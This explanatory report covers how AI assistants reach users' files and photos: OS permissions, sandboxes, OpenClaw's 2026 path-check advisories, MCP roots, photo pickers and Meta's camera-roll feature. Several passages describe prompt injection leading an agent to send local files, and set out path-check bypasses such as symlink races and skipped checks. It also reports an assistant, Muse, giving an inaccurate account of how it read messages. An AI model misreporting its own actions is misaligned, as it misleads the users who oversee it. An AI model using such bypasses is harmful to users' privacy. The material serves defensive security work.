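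Apple also split a setting called Device Control and Data Access, which had let an app read and send email, edit photos, record the screen and control other apps. The two new settings are Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for automation, where a user can let an agent work with Mail but not Messages. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that users can also make an app ask each time it needs access, and that a menu bar symbol shows when one app is controlling another. Some early testers found the symbol annoying because they could not dismiss it for apps they already trusted.

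The changes have not reached ordinary users yet. On December 1, AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) put the final release later in December. According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, the third beta removed hidden switches that had let testers turn off some of the new protections. The beta also made Full Disk Access slightly easier to grant, since the "+" button now shows apps that have recently asked for it.

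Existing permissions stay valid after the update, so someone who gave an assistant Full Disk Access in September will see no new warning and has to find and remove the old permission. For new permissions, the warning loses some of its value because users often approve such prompts without reading them. The narrower choices seem more promising than the stronger wording, because a folder-only permission limits the assistant even when the user approves it without reading.

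Vendors can add their own broad settings on top of the operating system's permissions. For example, ITPro reported on an unreleased option that would let Gemini open files without asking first. If Google releases it, macOS will still apply its own checks, and Gemini would need Full Disk Access to reach Messages or Mail. But turning the option on would remove the user's last chance to refuse access to a particular file.

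### Finding out what an assistant has read

Aten asked Muse how it got the text, and according to Meta the answer was wrong. A model generates explanations of its actions the same way it generates any other text, and it can't check them unless the software gives it a record of which files were opened and how. In a product like Muse, ordinary program code probably copies the messages and later passes the text to the model without any indication of how it was obtained. A model's statement that it has not read a folder is therefore not evidence that it hasn't.

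Other records are better, but each covers only part of the question:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy settings on a Mac | Which apps have permission now | Past permissions, and which files an app opened |
| Menu bar symbol in macOS 27.3 | That one app is controlling another at that moment | Files that an app reads directly |
| Security software that logs permission events | Which app triggered a request | What the app did with the access |
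| The assistant's own activity log | What the developer chose to record | Anything the developer left out |

The settings might have helped explain Aten's case. If macOS had refused Muse's attempt to read the database, Muse could have appeared in the list with its switch off. If a user had allowed it, Muse should have appeared with its switch on. Aten says it did not appear at all, which fits neither possibility well. Someone may have removed the entry, or macOS may have attributed the access to another program. The row number is firmer evidence that some software had worked through the database, but it doesn't show which permission allowed this.

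Security software can record events as they happen. 9to5Mac reports that macOS 15.4 began passing TCC events to such software so it could trace a permission request to the app responsible for it, though the feature was rough at first. Apple's framework for security software can also report each file a program opens. Somebody has to install the software beforehand, and few home users will. Even a complete list of opened files would not show which pictures the assistant sent to a remote model. That requires a log of the assistant's outgoing requests, which usually only the company that makes the assistant can provide.

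Microsoft says that AI agents on Windows must be able to produce logs of their activities, and that Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". This is a design principle for a feature still in preview, so users cannot yet rely on such a log.

### Agent accounts on Windows

In Microsoft's preview, by contrast, Windows gives the agent a separate account with its own session and desktop. The file permissions that keep one user out of another's documents can then keep the agent out too. The separate account also makes records clearer, because Windows can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

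The agent's account has limited access to the user's folders, with an exception for the six "known folders", which are Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the earliest version, turning on the feature gave agents read and write access to all six, and the only way to withdraw it was to turn the feature off. Since preview build 26100.7344, described in December 2025, each agent has its own settings page with three choices:

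- "Allow Always" lets the agent use the folders whenever it needs them.
- "Ask every time" makes Windows prompt the user when the agent needs them.
- "Never allow" refuses every request.

None of these settings separates the six folders, so a user can't give the agent access to Downloads, where the receipt might be, without also giving it access to Pictures. "Ask every time" limits only how long the access lasts. Under Microsoft's own principles, an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The separate account and the choice to ask each time partly meet this standard, but all-or-nothing access to the six folders does not.

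Microsoft says that people can share files with an agent account as they would with family or coworkers, so a careful user might avoid the problem by refusing access to the six folders and sharing a single folder that contains only the receipt. The agent could still read any folder that is open to every account on the computer, such as the public user folders, and use apps installed for all users. An administrator has to turn the feature on, which turns it on for everybody who uses the machine.

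As of October 2026, Microsoft was still developing the security framework that includes agent accounts and workspaces, according to Shivam. These accounts and workspaces cover only agents built to use them. The AI Components page in Windows settings does not list models that people run through programs such as LM Studio, Ollama or OpenClaw, so users can't rely on it to find every assistant on the computer.

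### Sandboxes that expose only a chosen folder

A developer can also limit an assistant more tightly than the operating system does by default. One method relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file. Before the assistant runs a command, its software attaches a list of allowed locations to the new process. The kernel applies the list to that process and any program it starts, so an injected instruction can't get around it by launching a different tool. macOS has a built-in mechanism for this called Seatbelt, and Linux has several, including Landlock and bubblewrap.

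Sandbox rules treat reading and writing separately, and coding assistants have often restricted only writing. When Anthropic released a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025, commands could change files only in the folder where the user had started the assistant, but could read most of the disk by default. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Codex took a similar approach, and their "read-only" mode prevented changes but left files across the disk readable.

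The developers had practical reasons for limiting writes rather than reads. Commands need compilers, libraries and settings from all over the disk, so blocking those reads breaks ordinary work. Limiting writes also prevents the most visible disasters, such as an assistant deleting a folder of photographs. It does much less for privacy, because a command that can't alter a passport scan can still read it and print its contents for the model. Both products therefore also restricted commands' network access, which makes it harder for a command to send out what it has read. But the model still receives whatever the command prints, and if the model runs in a data centre, that text has already left the computer.

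A virtual machine can limit an assistant's commands to one folder of the user's files. The commands run inside a simulated computer with its own disk and kernel, and the user's real computer shares one folder with it. They can't open a photo elsewhere on the real disk because that file doesn't exist inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant released in January 2026, used this design on the Mac at launch, attaching the folders the user chose.

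The name of a permission profile can be misleading. Shivam reports that the "Read-only" profile in OpenClaw's Windows setup lets the agent see the screen and device information but not run commands. Access to the screen may be a broad permission for someone worried about what an assistant sees. OpenClaw also runs its agent through Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lets Linux software run alongside Windows programs. The subsystem normally gives Linux programs access to the Windows drives, so it does not hide the user's files unless someone changes the setting.

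The main arrangements compare as follows. Users can tighten or loosen most of them.

| Arrangement | What the assistant's commands can read | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mac app with consent for Documents | All of Documents, plus unprotected folders | The same |
| Mac app with Full Disk Access | Nearly everything the user can | The same |
| Windows agent account, after consent | The six known folders and shared locations | The same |
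| Claude Code's sandbox at its 2025 release | Most of the disk | The working directory |
| Codex's read-only mode in 2025 | Most of the disk | Nothing |
| Virtual machine with one folder attached | That folder | That folder, unless the user attaches it as read-only |

How well a working directory confines an assistant depends on what enforces it. Shivam describes LM Studio's Bionic, which can search files, edit them and run shell commands within a directory that the user selects. If the kernel or a virtual machine enforces that boundary, a command that names a file elsewhere fails. If only the assistant's own code checks it, a mistake in that code can let the command through. Users can test the boundary by placing a harmless file outside the folder and running a command that tries to open it. An error from the operating system is good evidence that the boundary works, but a refusal from the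 model is not, because the model might run the command another time.

Even a strong sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. If an assistant uses a virtual machine, its desktop app still runs on the user's computer with whatever permissions the user has given it, and it may have connectors to mail, the browser or the photo library. Muse's virtual machine is on Meta's servers, which keeps the agent's commands away from the user's disk. The dispute over Aten's messages concerned software on the Mac copying data to Meta, so the virtual machine did not prevent it.

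## Checking file paths inside the assistant's software

A user may allow an assistant into Documents but want it to use only one folder there. If no sandbox enforces that limit, the assistant's own code has to compare every requested path with that folder. Developers have got this comparison wrong in many ways, although it looks like it needs only a few lines of code.

OpenClaw has an unusually full public record of such mistakes, because its maintainers published hundreds of security advisories in the first half of 2026.

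### How a file name turns into a picture

If the user attaches a picture to a message, the software already has the data. Otherwise, the model or a tool produces text that names a file, such as the path of last week's receipt, and the software opens it. The software may then add the picture to the model's next input. It may also send the picture as an attachment, since OpenClaw's users often talk to their agents through Telegram, WhatsApp or Slack. OpenClaw's *Media understanding* describes another option for incoming pictures, in which a separate step puts the image into words and the main model receives only that description.

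Attachments need more care than pictures meant for the model, because a file can leave the device without the model reading it. In early 2026, OpenClaw took attachment paths from ordinary text. If a line in a tool's result began with a certain marker word, the software treated the rest of the line as the path of a file to send. A tool that drew a chart could therefore attach it just by printing its path. But anyone who could influence the text, usually through prompt injection, could also choose a file to send.

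*Media Into Codex and Across the OpenClaw Plugin Boundary*, a developer's design note, explains that OpenAI's Codex accepts an image from another program, such as OpenClaw, either as data or as a path on the local disk. If OpenClaw sends the data, it has already opened the file and can check what it opened. If it sends a path, Codex opens the file later, and by then the path may lead to a different file. Whichever program opens the file should therefore check it at that moment.

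### The loading check, step by step

Suppose the allowed folder is Receipts, inside Documents, and a request names a picture. A complete check has six steps, and the software refuses the request if any step fails.

1. Resolve the path to one real file. The software expands abbreviations such as the one for the home folder, works through any steps up to a parent folder, and follows symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location. Without this step, a path could start in Receipts and end in a folder of tax scans.
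2. Confirm that the real file lies in the allowed folder, comparing whole folder names. This blocks files elsewhere on the disk, including those in a neighbouring folder called "Receipts-private".
3. Open the file, then confirm that the opened file is the one that passed the check. Otherwise another program could swap in a link to a different file between the check and the reading.
4. Read the first bytes and confirm that they match a known image format. This stops a list of passwords from going out as a picture because somebody gave it a name ending in ".jpg".
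5. Check the size, and stop reading at a fixed limit. This keeps a huge file from exhausting the computer's memory and caps what one mistake can release.
6. Release the bytes that came from the opened file, and only to the destination in the request. If the software passed on the path instead, later code could open it again without a check.

The third step relies on a handle, the reference that an operating system returns when a program opens a file. A handle stays tied to that file even if someone changes what the file's name points to. OpenClaw now has a library called fs-safe that opens the file without following a link in the last part of the path, compares the handle with the path it checked, and reads only through the handle. Its functions for looking up a file's size or existence don't guarantee that a later read will reach the same file. Another program can also rewrite the file in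 place while the handle is open.

The gap between checking something and using it is usually a tiny fraction of a second in ordinary software, but it can be far longer in an agent. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies agents that check something with one tool call and act on it with another, so the model reasons in between. One of its proposals is to fuse such pairs of tools into a single call, which removes that delay.

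Resolving a path doesn't reveal hard links. A hard link gives a file a second name equivalent to the first, so a passport scan hard-linked into Receipts looks like an ordinary file there. The fs-safe library can refuse files that have more than one name, but according to its documentation, this check depends on information from the platform and is recommended only as an extra layer.

On Windows, even looking up a path can expose the user's login credentials. If the path points to a shared folder on another computer, Windows may reveal the credentials to that computer when it tries to connect. OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* explains that the software now rejects shared folders outside the allowed location before it looks them up.

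Checking the file type can keep login keys and databases from being sent as pictures, but it helps least with the data many users worry about most. A passport scan, for example, is a real image, so it passes the check. For private photos, nearly all the protection comes from the steps that determine where the file is.

### OpenClaw's flaws in 2026

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 advisories between January 31 and April 15, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 by May 15. These totals partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws. One coordinated audit produced the first 73, and more researchers joined as the project got better at handling reports. The twelve flaws below all involve reading local files, mostly for attachments. The advisories describe what an attacker could have done and aren't evidence that anyone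 did it.

The earliest flaw was in the function that examined the text after the marker word. GCVE's *GHSA-R8G4-86FX-92MQ* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws that covers CVE-2026-25475, reproduces the code. The function looked only at how the path began, and accepted any that started at the top of the disk, in the home folder, in the current folder or in the folder above it. It did not compare the path with an allowed folder or check that the file was a picture. In effect it tested whether some text looked like a path, but the rest of the software used it to check whether to read the file. An agent could therefore have sent its user's login keys to a chat.

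OpenClaw, which numbers its versions by date, fixed this in version 2026.1.30, but the security company Mondoo lists a later flaw in the same function and a companion function. Both functions still let some paths through up to version 2026.3.23, partly because of an exception for bare file names.

OpenClaw's extension for Feishu, a workplace chat service, had its own code for reading files. According to *GHSA-8jpq-5h99-ff5r* (2026), an entry in the public database OSV, the extension treated a picture's address as a path on the local disk and read the file directly. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this by deleting that code and sending the requests through shared functions that allowed reads only from approved folders.

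OSV's *GHSA-jjgj-cpp9-cvpv* (2026) describes a flaw in those shared functions. Their default list of allowed folders included the system's shared temporary folder, where all kinds of programs leave working files. The check correctly followed links and compared whole folder names, and the demonstration published with the advisory confirms that it blocked a sensitive system file. But a malicious tool could answer a normal request, add a line naming another program's temporary file, and have OpenClaw post that file to a chat. It could also return an image and put the path in a separate field, without a marker word. Version 2026.2.21 fixed the flaw.

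A second check, used for agents in a sandbox, also trusted the shared temporary folder. OSV's *GHSA-33hm-cq8r-wc49* (2026) reports that the code for attachments then treated the resulting paths as already validated. In version 2026.2.24, the maintainers narrowed the trusted temporary folder to one that OpenClaw manages and added automated tests to prevent a return to the shared folder. The same version fixed a flaw recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-27522* (2026), in which the actions for sending an attachment and setting a chat group's icon skipped the allowed-folder check if the user had not configured a sandbox, leaving those users with neither protection.

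OpenClaw's message tool accepted a file under several parameter names, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33581* (2026) reports that two of the alternative names bypassed the allowed-folder check. OSV's *CVE-2026-35668* (2026) reports that the same two names let a sandboxed agent read files in other agents' workspaces. Version 2026.3.24 fixed both vulnerabilities. Developers can avoid this kind of mistake by converting every request into one standard form before checking it. Checking when the file is opened is safer still, because the parameter's name no longer matters by then.

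Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the advisory for CVE-2026-41366, describes a subtler error in which the software added a requested file's own folder to the allowed list, so the request always passed. The maintainers rated the error medium severity instead of critical because it happened only where the user's settings already permitted wider file access. They fixed it in version 2026.3.31.

Two flaws in OpenClaw's web chat followed in April, and version 2026.4.15 fixed both. GCVE's *GHSA-MR34-9552-QR95* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-41389, reports that the chat could embed files named in a tool's result without applying the allowed-folder policy. GitLab's *GHSA-qc5j-2mqx-x83q* (2026) traces this flaw back only to version 2026.4.7, so it was recent. OSV's *CVE-2026-44996* (2026) describes the second flaw, which was in the code that embedded audio. OSV's *GHSA-gfg9-5357-hv4c* (2026) calls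 its impact narrow because the file needed an audio-like name and had to be under a size limit. It treats prompt injection as only one way to deliver the attack and attributes the flaw to the "missing local-root containment check".

The last of the twelve was a race condition. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) explains that someone could swap in a link after the check but before the read, and so get data from outside the sandbox's folder. Since version 2026.4.22, the code has opened the file first and verified the opened file before returning anything.

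### Why the same mistake kept returning

In six of the twelve cases, a request reached the disk by a route that skipped the check: the Feishu extension, the attachment and icon actions, the two flaws with alternative parameter names, and the two in web chat. In three, the check ran but used a list that was too broad. Two came from the weak functions for recognising paths, and one was the race. The twelve are a selection, so the proportions are weak evidence about OpenClaw's flaws as a whole.

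The six skipped checks are the most instructive, because the project had a working check for most of that time. The advisory about the temporary folder names the function as it stood in February, and the maintainers fixed audio embedding in April by calling that same function. Each new feature had come with its own code for loading files, and whoever wrote it had to know that the check existed and remember to use it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* similarly finds that the wider set of advisories clusters around fragile assumptions about text and around trust decisions scattered across the program.

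Developers also loosened the checks when legitimate requests failed. The change log in steipete's *refactor(media): harden localRoots bypass*, a code change from February, lists two repairs for pictures in an agent's own workspace that OpenClaw had wrongly refused, both of which involved adding the workspace to the allowed folders. The same code let callers skip the check if they had supposedly done their own. The February change required those callers to supply their own function for reading the file, and it stopped anyone from listing the whole disk as an allowed folder. The attachment code kept its exemption because the path had been validated in an earlier step, the same one that trusted the shared temporary folder.

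File access flaws also occur outside OpenClaw. The security company TrendAI studied 9,695 servers that provide tools to AI assistants and found 4,982 security issues in 2,259 of them. These issues included unrestricted file access, but also other flaws, such as ones that let attackers run commands, so the total does not measure how often path checks fail. Popular and verified servers were not reliably safer.

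### One loader, short-lived references and narrow defaults

The most direct fix is a single loader that every feature has to use. With the fs-safe library, the developer names a trusted folder once and gets an object that can open files only inside it. The library reads at most 16 MiB by default, enough for most phone photos but too little for most videos. OpenClaw tells plugin authors to use its helper functions whenever a path comes from a message, a model's output, a configuration file or a plugin's input.

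A shared loader has drawbacks. Some of the protection depends on the operating system. On Windows, for example, secure reading of credential files fails if an optional component is missing. A strict mode blocks certain operations, such as deleting or moving files, where the platform can't fully protect them, and the extra checks can add delay. A bug in the loader affects every feature that uses it, though one fix repairs them all. Libraries for other languages can pass some of the work to the kernel. On recent Linux versions, the Rust library *path_jail* can have the kernel reject any path that leaves the folder as it opens the file.

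The loader protects only the code that calls it. OpenClaw's documentation describes fs-safe as a guardrail for trusted code and "not a sandbox". A shell command can bypass the loader by opening a file directly. According to Anthropic's documentation, a version of Claude Desktop that companies manage resolves each folder's path before checking it against an administrator's list, so links can't be used to reach folders outside the list. In the app's coding sessions, however, only a sandbox confines shell commands. That sandbox does not apply on Windows, where the list does not confine shell commands either.

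Another remedy is to replace file paths in the model's requests with codes. When the user attaches a photo or picks one from search results, the software opens the file through the full check, keeps a private copy, and gives the model a long random code. The model puts this code in its requests, and the software looks it up in its own table and rejects any code that isn't there. Parent folders, links and similar names no longer matter, because the request contains no path to resolve. The code works much like the tickets that Hardy proposed for the compiler.

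Such a reference should work only in the conversation that created it, or one agent could use another's. It should also expire. The fs-safe library has a file store that can cap each file's size and delete old files. Its sample code accepts pictures of up to 5 MiB and deletes those older than ten minutes.

Short expiry times make the assistant less useful. A user who returns after lunch and asks it to send the receipt again may have to attach the picture a second time. The private copy also leaves another derived copy on the disk until something deletes it. References help only if the software is careful about issuing them, because a tool that issues a code for any path the model supplies still has the original problem.

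The easiest remedy is to limit which folders the assistant can access by default. OpenClaw replaced the shared temporary folder with one of its own, and Anthropic advises administrators to list the folders people work in, not the home folder, which contains login keys. But users then have to move files into an allowed folder, and an assistant that can't send a photo from the desktop seems broken.

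OpenClaw's *Media and attachments* explains that the current default lets an agent attach any local file it can already read, as long as the file is a picture, a recording or one of several document types. A stricter setting limits attachments to the workspace, OpenClaw's temporary and media storage, and files that the sandbox has validated. The default is convenient, and it makes some sense for text, since an agent that can read a letter can usually repeat it in a chat. It makes less sense for photos when the model runs locally, because reading a photo then releases nothing, while attaching it sends the original to a chat company's servers.

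### Folder limits in the Model Context Protocol

Many assistants get their file tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A client inside the assistant's software talks to servers that provide the tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's developer kits.

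The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a feature called roots, which lets a client tell a server which folders to use. When the server requests the list, the client replies with folder addresses and optional names. MCP's official specification, *Roots* (2026), describes the list as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". Clients must check the addresses they send, but servers only "should" respect them, a word that in technical standards leaves room for exceptions. Nothing in the protocol stops a server from reading elsewhere.

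The July 28, 2026 version deprecates roots, so new software should not adopt the feature, though it stays in the specification for at least a year. Van Gent (2026) gives three reasons in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*: few clients and servers used roots, servers were free to ignore them, and clearer alternatives existed. Van Gent also expects security to improve, because servers will no longer learn the layout of the user's disk. The improvement is probably small for servers on the user's own computer, which can often list the disk themselves.

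The specification suggests three replacements, and they differ as limits:

- Server configuration fixes the folders when the server starts. It works as a limit if the server checks paths correctly, but the same folders then apply to every task.
- Tool parameters name a folder or file in each call. They can fit the task closely, but the model normally writes them, so they limit nothing unless the client or server checks them.
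- Resource addresses are identifiers for items that a server offers. They can work like short-lived references if the server hands them out sparingly.

MCP's reference file server takes its allowed folders from its configuration, and in 2025 its path check failed in two ways. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes both flaws. In one, the server checked whether a requested path began with the text of an allowed folder's path, so a server limited to Receipts would also open Receipts-private. Including the separator after the folder's name (`Receipts/`) in the comparison would have closed this gap.

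The other flaw involved links. The server resolved each link and raised an error if the real file was outside the allowed folders. But the code that caught this error also handled files that did not exist yet because the assistant was about to create them, and for those it checked the parent folder instead. So when a link was refused, the server checked the folder that contained the link, which was an allowed folder, and let the request through. Someone who could place a link in an allowed folder could use it to reach any file that the server's account could read or change.

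During Beber's tests, Claude compared a folder it had just used with its list of allowed folders and remarked that the mismatch might be a security vulnerability, but the server had already opened the folder. Beber reported the flaws on March 30, 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on July 1. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), on the name comparison, and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), on links, both advise upgrading to version 2025.7.1.

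The table below applies two checks to six requests, with Documents/Receipts as the only allowed folder. The naive check tests only whether the path as written in the request begins with the allowed folder's path. The full check follows the six steps above.

| Request | Naive check | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| A path that starts in Receipts, then steps up and over to a folder of tax scans | Allows | Refuses: the real file is outside the folder |
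| A photo in the neighbouring folder Receipts-private | Allows | Refuses: the whole folder name does not match |
| A link in Receipts that points to a passport scan elsewhere | Allows | Refuses: the link leads outside the folder |
| A list of passwords in Receipts with a name ending in ".jpg" | Allows | Refuses: the contents are not an image |
| A receipt reached through a link on the desktop that leads into Receipts | Refuses | Allows, unless the loader rejects all links |
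| A passport photo that the user saved in Receipts by mistake | Allows | Allows |

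## Access to the photo library

Phones keep most of their pictures in a photo library, and apps request them through the operating system instead of opening files by name. The photos an app can read depend mainly on the kind of permission the user has given it. iPhones and Android phones both offer three kinds, which differ in how many photos the app can read, how long access lasts and who has to find the right picture.

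### Full access, limited access and the picker

With full access, an app can read every photo and video in the library, including those the user takes later, until the user withdraws the permission. With limited access, which Google calls partial access, the user selects some photos and the app can read them again without asking. With a picker, the user chooses items for a single request in a window run by the system, and the app needs no permission to read the library.

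Apple introduced limited access with iOS 14 in 2020. An app in this mode can see only the photos the user selects and any pictures the app itself saved to the library. The app can't open the user's albums or anything in shared albums, according to WWDCNotes, a site with notes on Apple's developer sessions. The app can't see new photos until the user adds them to the selection. According to the developer site mackuba.eu, iOS lets the user change the selection when the app restarts and tries to read the library, though a developer can replace this with a button.

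Google added its version of partial photo access in Android 14. Android Developers' *Permitir acesso parcial a fotos e vídeos*, a guide for app makers, describes a permission window in which the user can allow everything, select photos and videos, or refuse. An app's access to the selected items "expires eventually", so the developer has to be ready to request it again. But an app that had full access before the phone was upgraded to Android 14 keeps it until the user changes the setting.

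Both companies also had to deal with apps written before limited access existed. Apple's older functions report full access even when the user has selected only a few photos. Android does much the same until the app goes into the background. Comments in a copy of its source code hosted by the e Foundation call this a "false grant state". This keeps old apps working, but an assistant that trusts the reported status may wrongly tell the user that a photo doesn't exist. The same kind of mistake can happen when macOS refuses access to a folder. The newer functions avoid this problem because they distinguish limited from full access.

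### What happens when an app opens a picker

On Android, a request for the shop receipt goes through these steps:

1. The user taps a button to attach a picture. The app asks the system to open a picker, and specifies which kinds of file it accepts and how many.
2. The system opens the picker, which is a separate program with its own permission to read the library. The Android Open Source Project describes it as part of the component that manages the phone's media, relying on permissions that it already holds.
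3. The picker shows the library on the screen, newest photos first. The app receives none of these pictures.
4. The user scrolls or searches, then taps the receipt.
5. The system gives the app a reference to that one photo. If the user closes the window without choosing, the app gets an empty answer.
6. The app uses the reference to read the photo. By default, Android removes the location data from the file.
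7. The reference stops working when the phone restarts or the app stops. Android Developers' *Photo picker* explains that an app can ask to keep it for longer, for example to finish uploading a large file.

The app can't see the other photos because it has no permission to search the library, and its reference works only for the receipt. In Hardy's terms, the reference is a ticket for one photo. The iPhone's picker also runs outside the app and gives it only the chosen items.

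Some Android apps now show the picker inside their own window, beside the camera button. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Android introduces Embedded Photo Picker for in-app media selection* reports that Android still draws the picker and that the app can't draw over it or change it. Otherwise, an app might cover part of the picker and trick someone into choosing the wrong photo.

The protection covers only the picker. When access ends in step 7, the system can't recall a copy that the app has already made or uploaded. An assistant with permission to capture the screen might also see the thumbnails in step 3, and one that can operate the phone might tap through the picker and make the choice instead of the user.

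### Location, dates, albums and faces

A photo file usually records when the photo was taken and often includes the coordinates. The library also stores albums and favourites. The three grants expose this extra information to different degrees.

| Information | Full access | Limited access | Picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | iPhone: yes. Android: only with a further permission | The same, for the selected photos | iPhone: yes, unless the user leaves them out. Android: no, unless the user includes them |
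| Date and time | Yes | For the selected photos | For the chosen photos |
| Albums | Yes | iPhone: none of the user's albums. Android: possibly the folder names of the selected photos | No |
| Faces | In every photo | In the selected photos | In the chosen photos |

A photo's coordinates are stored in a separate part of the file, so systems can strip them. Since Android 10, an app that opens a photo in the ordinary way gets a version without coordinates. CommonsWare's *EXIF Metadata Redaction* explains that an app needs the media location permission to get them and must then specifically request the original file. Android's media index also stopped storing coordinates, so an app can't search it for every photo taken on one street. But Google advises developers to request the media location permission together with the photo permission so that the user sees fewer prompts. A user who allows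 full photo access may therefore also allow access to coordinates without noticing.

Removing coordinates from photos can break useful features. Lund (2025), in *ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION permission required to prevent stripping exif data when transferring files*, complained that photos sent from an Android phone arrived without their GPS data when the app lacked the permission. A developer on Google Issue Tracker objected that Google seemed to be forcing everyone to use a picker that deliberately removes location. This gave an app that sorts holiday photos on a map a reason to prefer broad access.

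Google lets users choose in the photo picker whether to share a photo's location. Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026) describes a prompt, "Include location info?", in apps that adopt the feature. Google released it in the August 2026 system update, and Android Authority's *This fan-favorite image editor is the first app* (2026) names Snapseed, Google's photo editor, as the first app to use it. Android saves the answer for each app until the user changes it with a button in the picker. Someone who includes the location of a beach photo may therefore later send the coordinates of their kitchen with a photo of a receipt taken there. Ordinary software can then turn the coordinates into an address, as Mickens and colleagues did in Priva-See.

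The systems don't strip dates in the same way, and dates are often useful to an expense assistant. The systems can't remove faces without altering the picture. Apps don't automatically receive the groups that a phone's gallery makes of familiar people, but a model can compare the faces in any photos it receives. It can also often recognise a place without coordinates.

iOS 27 makes some of this information easier for users to see. MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App* describes an "Identity Documents" folder that gathers pictures of passports and licences. The folder is worth checking before granting an app full access, because the app can then read every picture in it. Users can also now add keywords to photos on an iPhone. Apple says that exported files include these keywords but that apps can't search the library by them. A user could therefore tag receipts with "expenses",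 but an assistant couldn't request only those photos. A permission that allowed this would suit the task well.

### Google Play's policy on broad access

Before these options existed, broad access was normal. *PhotoSafer* (2018) examined the 200 most popular free Android apps on the download site Apkpure and found that 82% could read all the photos stored on a phone. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) found that 66.9% of the newer iPhone apps in its sample could ask for the photo library. These figures don't show a trend because they cover different systems and samples. They count what apps could request, not how many users agreed or what people choose now that the permission window lets them share only selected photos.

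Google's photo picker needed no permission and worked on most phones, but Android Authority reported in 2024 that many developers still had not adopted it. Google therefore used its app store rules to restrict broad access to users' files. It justified the restriction by noting that these files often include family photos and financial documents, and that broad access increases security risks (Android Developers Blog, 2025).

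Google announced its policy on photo access in October 2023 and made full compliance mandatory on May 28, 2025. Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* sets out the current version. An app for Android 13 or later may request broad access to photos only if a system picker can't support its core function. Gallery apps qualify, but apps that only need a profile picture or a photo of a cheque don't. Having built its own picker doesn't qualify an app either. A developer who wants the permission has to file a declaration, and Google can remove apps that don't comply. Even an app that qualifies must make a reasonable effort to serve users who refuse broad access.

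It isn't clear how this rule applies to an assistant. Google's similar rule for contacts, which took effect in October 2026 for apps built for Android 17, lists "AI-driven agents" among the accepted uses, but the photo rule doesn't. A developer could argue that a picker is technically insufficient because it doesn't let the assistant search the library for the user, and Google would have to decide whether that search is a core function or a convenience. The photo rule also doesn't cover apps installed from outside Google Play.

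In its app review guidelines, Apple asks developers to use a picker where possible instead of requesting full access to photos. An iPhone app can still ask for the whole library, and the user decides whether to allow it.

### Facebook's camera-roll suggestions

An app can keep using the photo access that a user granted to post a single picture. Facebook, for example, has two features that suggest posts from the photos on a user's phone. The older one, launched in 2023, uses basic information such as when the user took a photo or whether they marked it as a favourite, according to Which?'s *Facebook could be accessing your photos*. The newer one, which Meta began testing in the United States and Canada in June 2025, sends photos to Meta's servers.

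Users came across the newer feature when they started a Story, Facebook's format for short-lived posts. BGR's *Facebook wants you to give Meta AI access to every photo* (2025) reproduces the prompt, in which Meta asked them to "allow cloud processing" in return for collages, recaps and AI-restyled pictures. Meta said it would select media from the camera roll based on time, location or themes and upload it "on an ongoing basis". It also said that only the user would see the suggestions and that it would not use the photos to target advertisements. People who tapped "Allow" also accepted Meta's AI terms, which allow it to analyse images, including facial features.

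Meta said it uploaded 30 days' worth of photos at a time, but that suggestions based on themes such as pets, weddings and graduations might include older pictures. This is a large exception, since many older photos in a library fit such themes. Even without it, a 30-day window gives less protection than it may seem to, because it moves forward each day and eventually covers every new photo. For a user who takes 80 photos a week, it covers about 340 at any moment. Meta uploads only a selection from the window, but it has not said how large the selection is.

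Meta has changed its wording about AI training more than once. Hyperallergic's *New Meta AI Feature Raises Photo Privacy Concerns* reports a spokesperson's statement that, in the June 2025 test, Meta might use the photos to improve its suggestions but did not use them to improve AI models "in this test". The spokesperson did not say on the record whether Meta would train on them in the future, and the AI terms reserved a right to use personal information to improve AI. PetaPixel's *Meta Wants Its AI to Learn From Your Camera Roll* (2025) also reported that Meta said it did not "currently" train on the pictures.

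When Meta launched the feature across the United States and Canada in October 2025, it gave a broader and clearer assurance in *New Facebook Feature Suggests Edits and Collages to Share* (2025) that it would not use camera-roll media to improve its AI unless the user edited the media with Meta's AI tools or shared it. But the feature exists to encourage people to edit and share, so the more it succeeds, the more photos Meta can use to improve its AI.

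In April 2026, Meta extended the feature to the EU and Britain. Meta's *Now Rolling Out* (2026) narrows the exception to photos that the user publishes or shares in interactions with Meta's AI features. Punto Informatico's *Anche in Italia Facebook accede alle foto per i collage* reports that the photos should disappear from Meta's servers within 30 days after a user switches the feature off.

The new prompt is also more open about the analysis. According to the wording quoted in Social Media Today's *Facebook wants to scan users’ camera rolls for content*, Meta analyses media in the camera roll and uploads a selection based on date, location, themes, objects and the presence of people. To choose photos by the objects in them, software has to examine far more pictures than it uploads. Meta presents the feature as a way to find good photos among "screenshots, receipts and random snapshots",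 and the software has to identify the receipts to leave them out.

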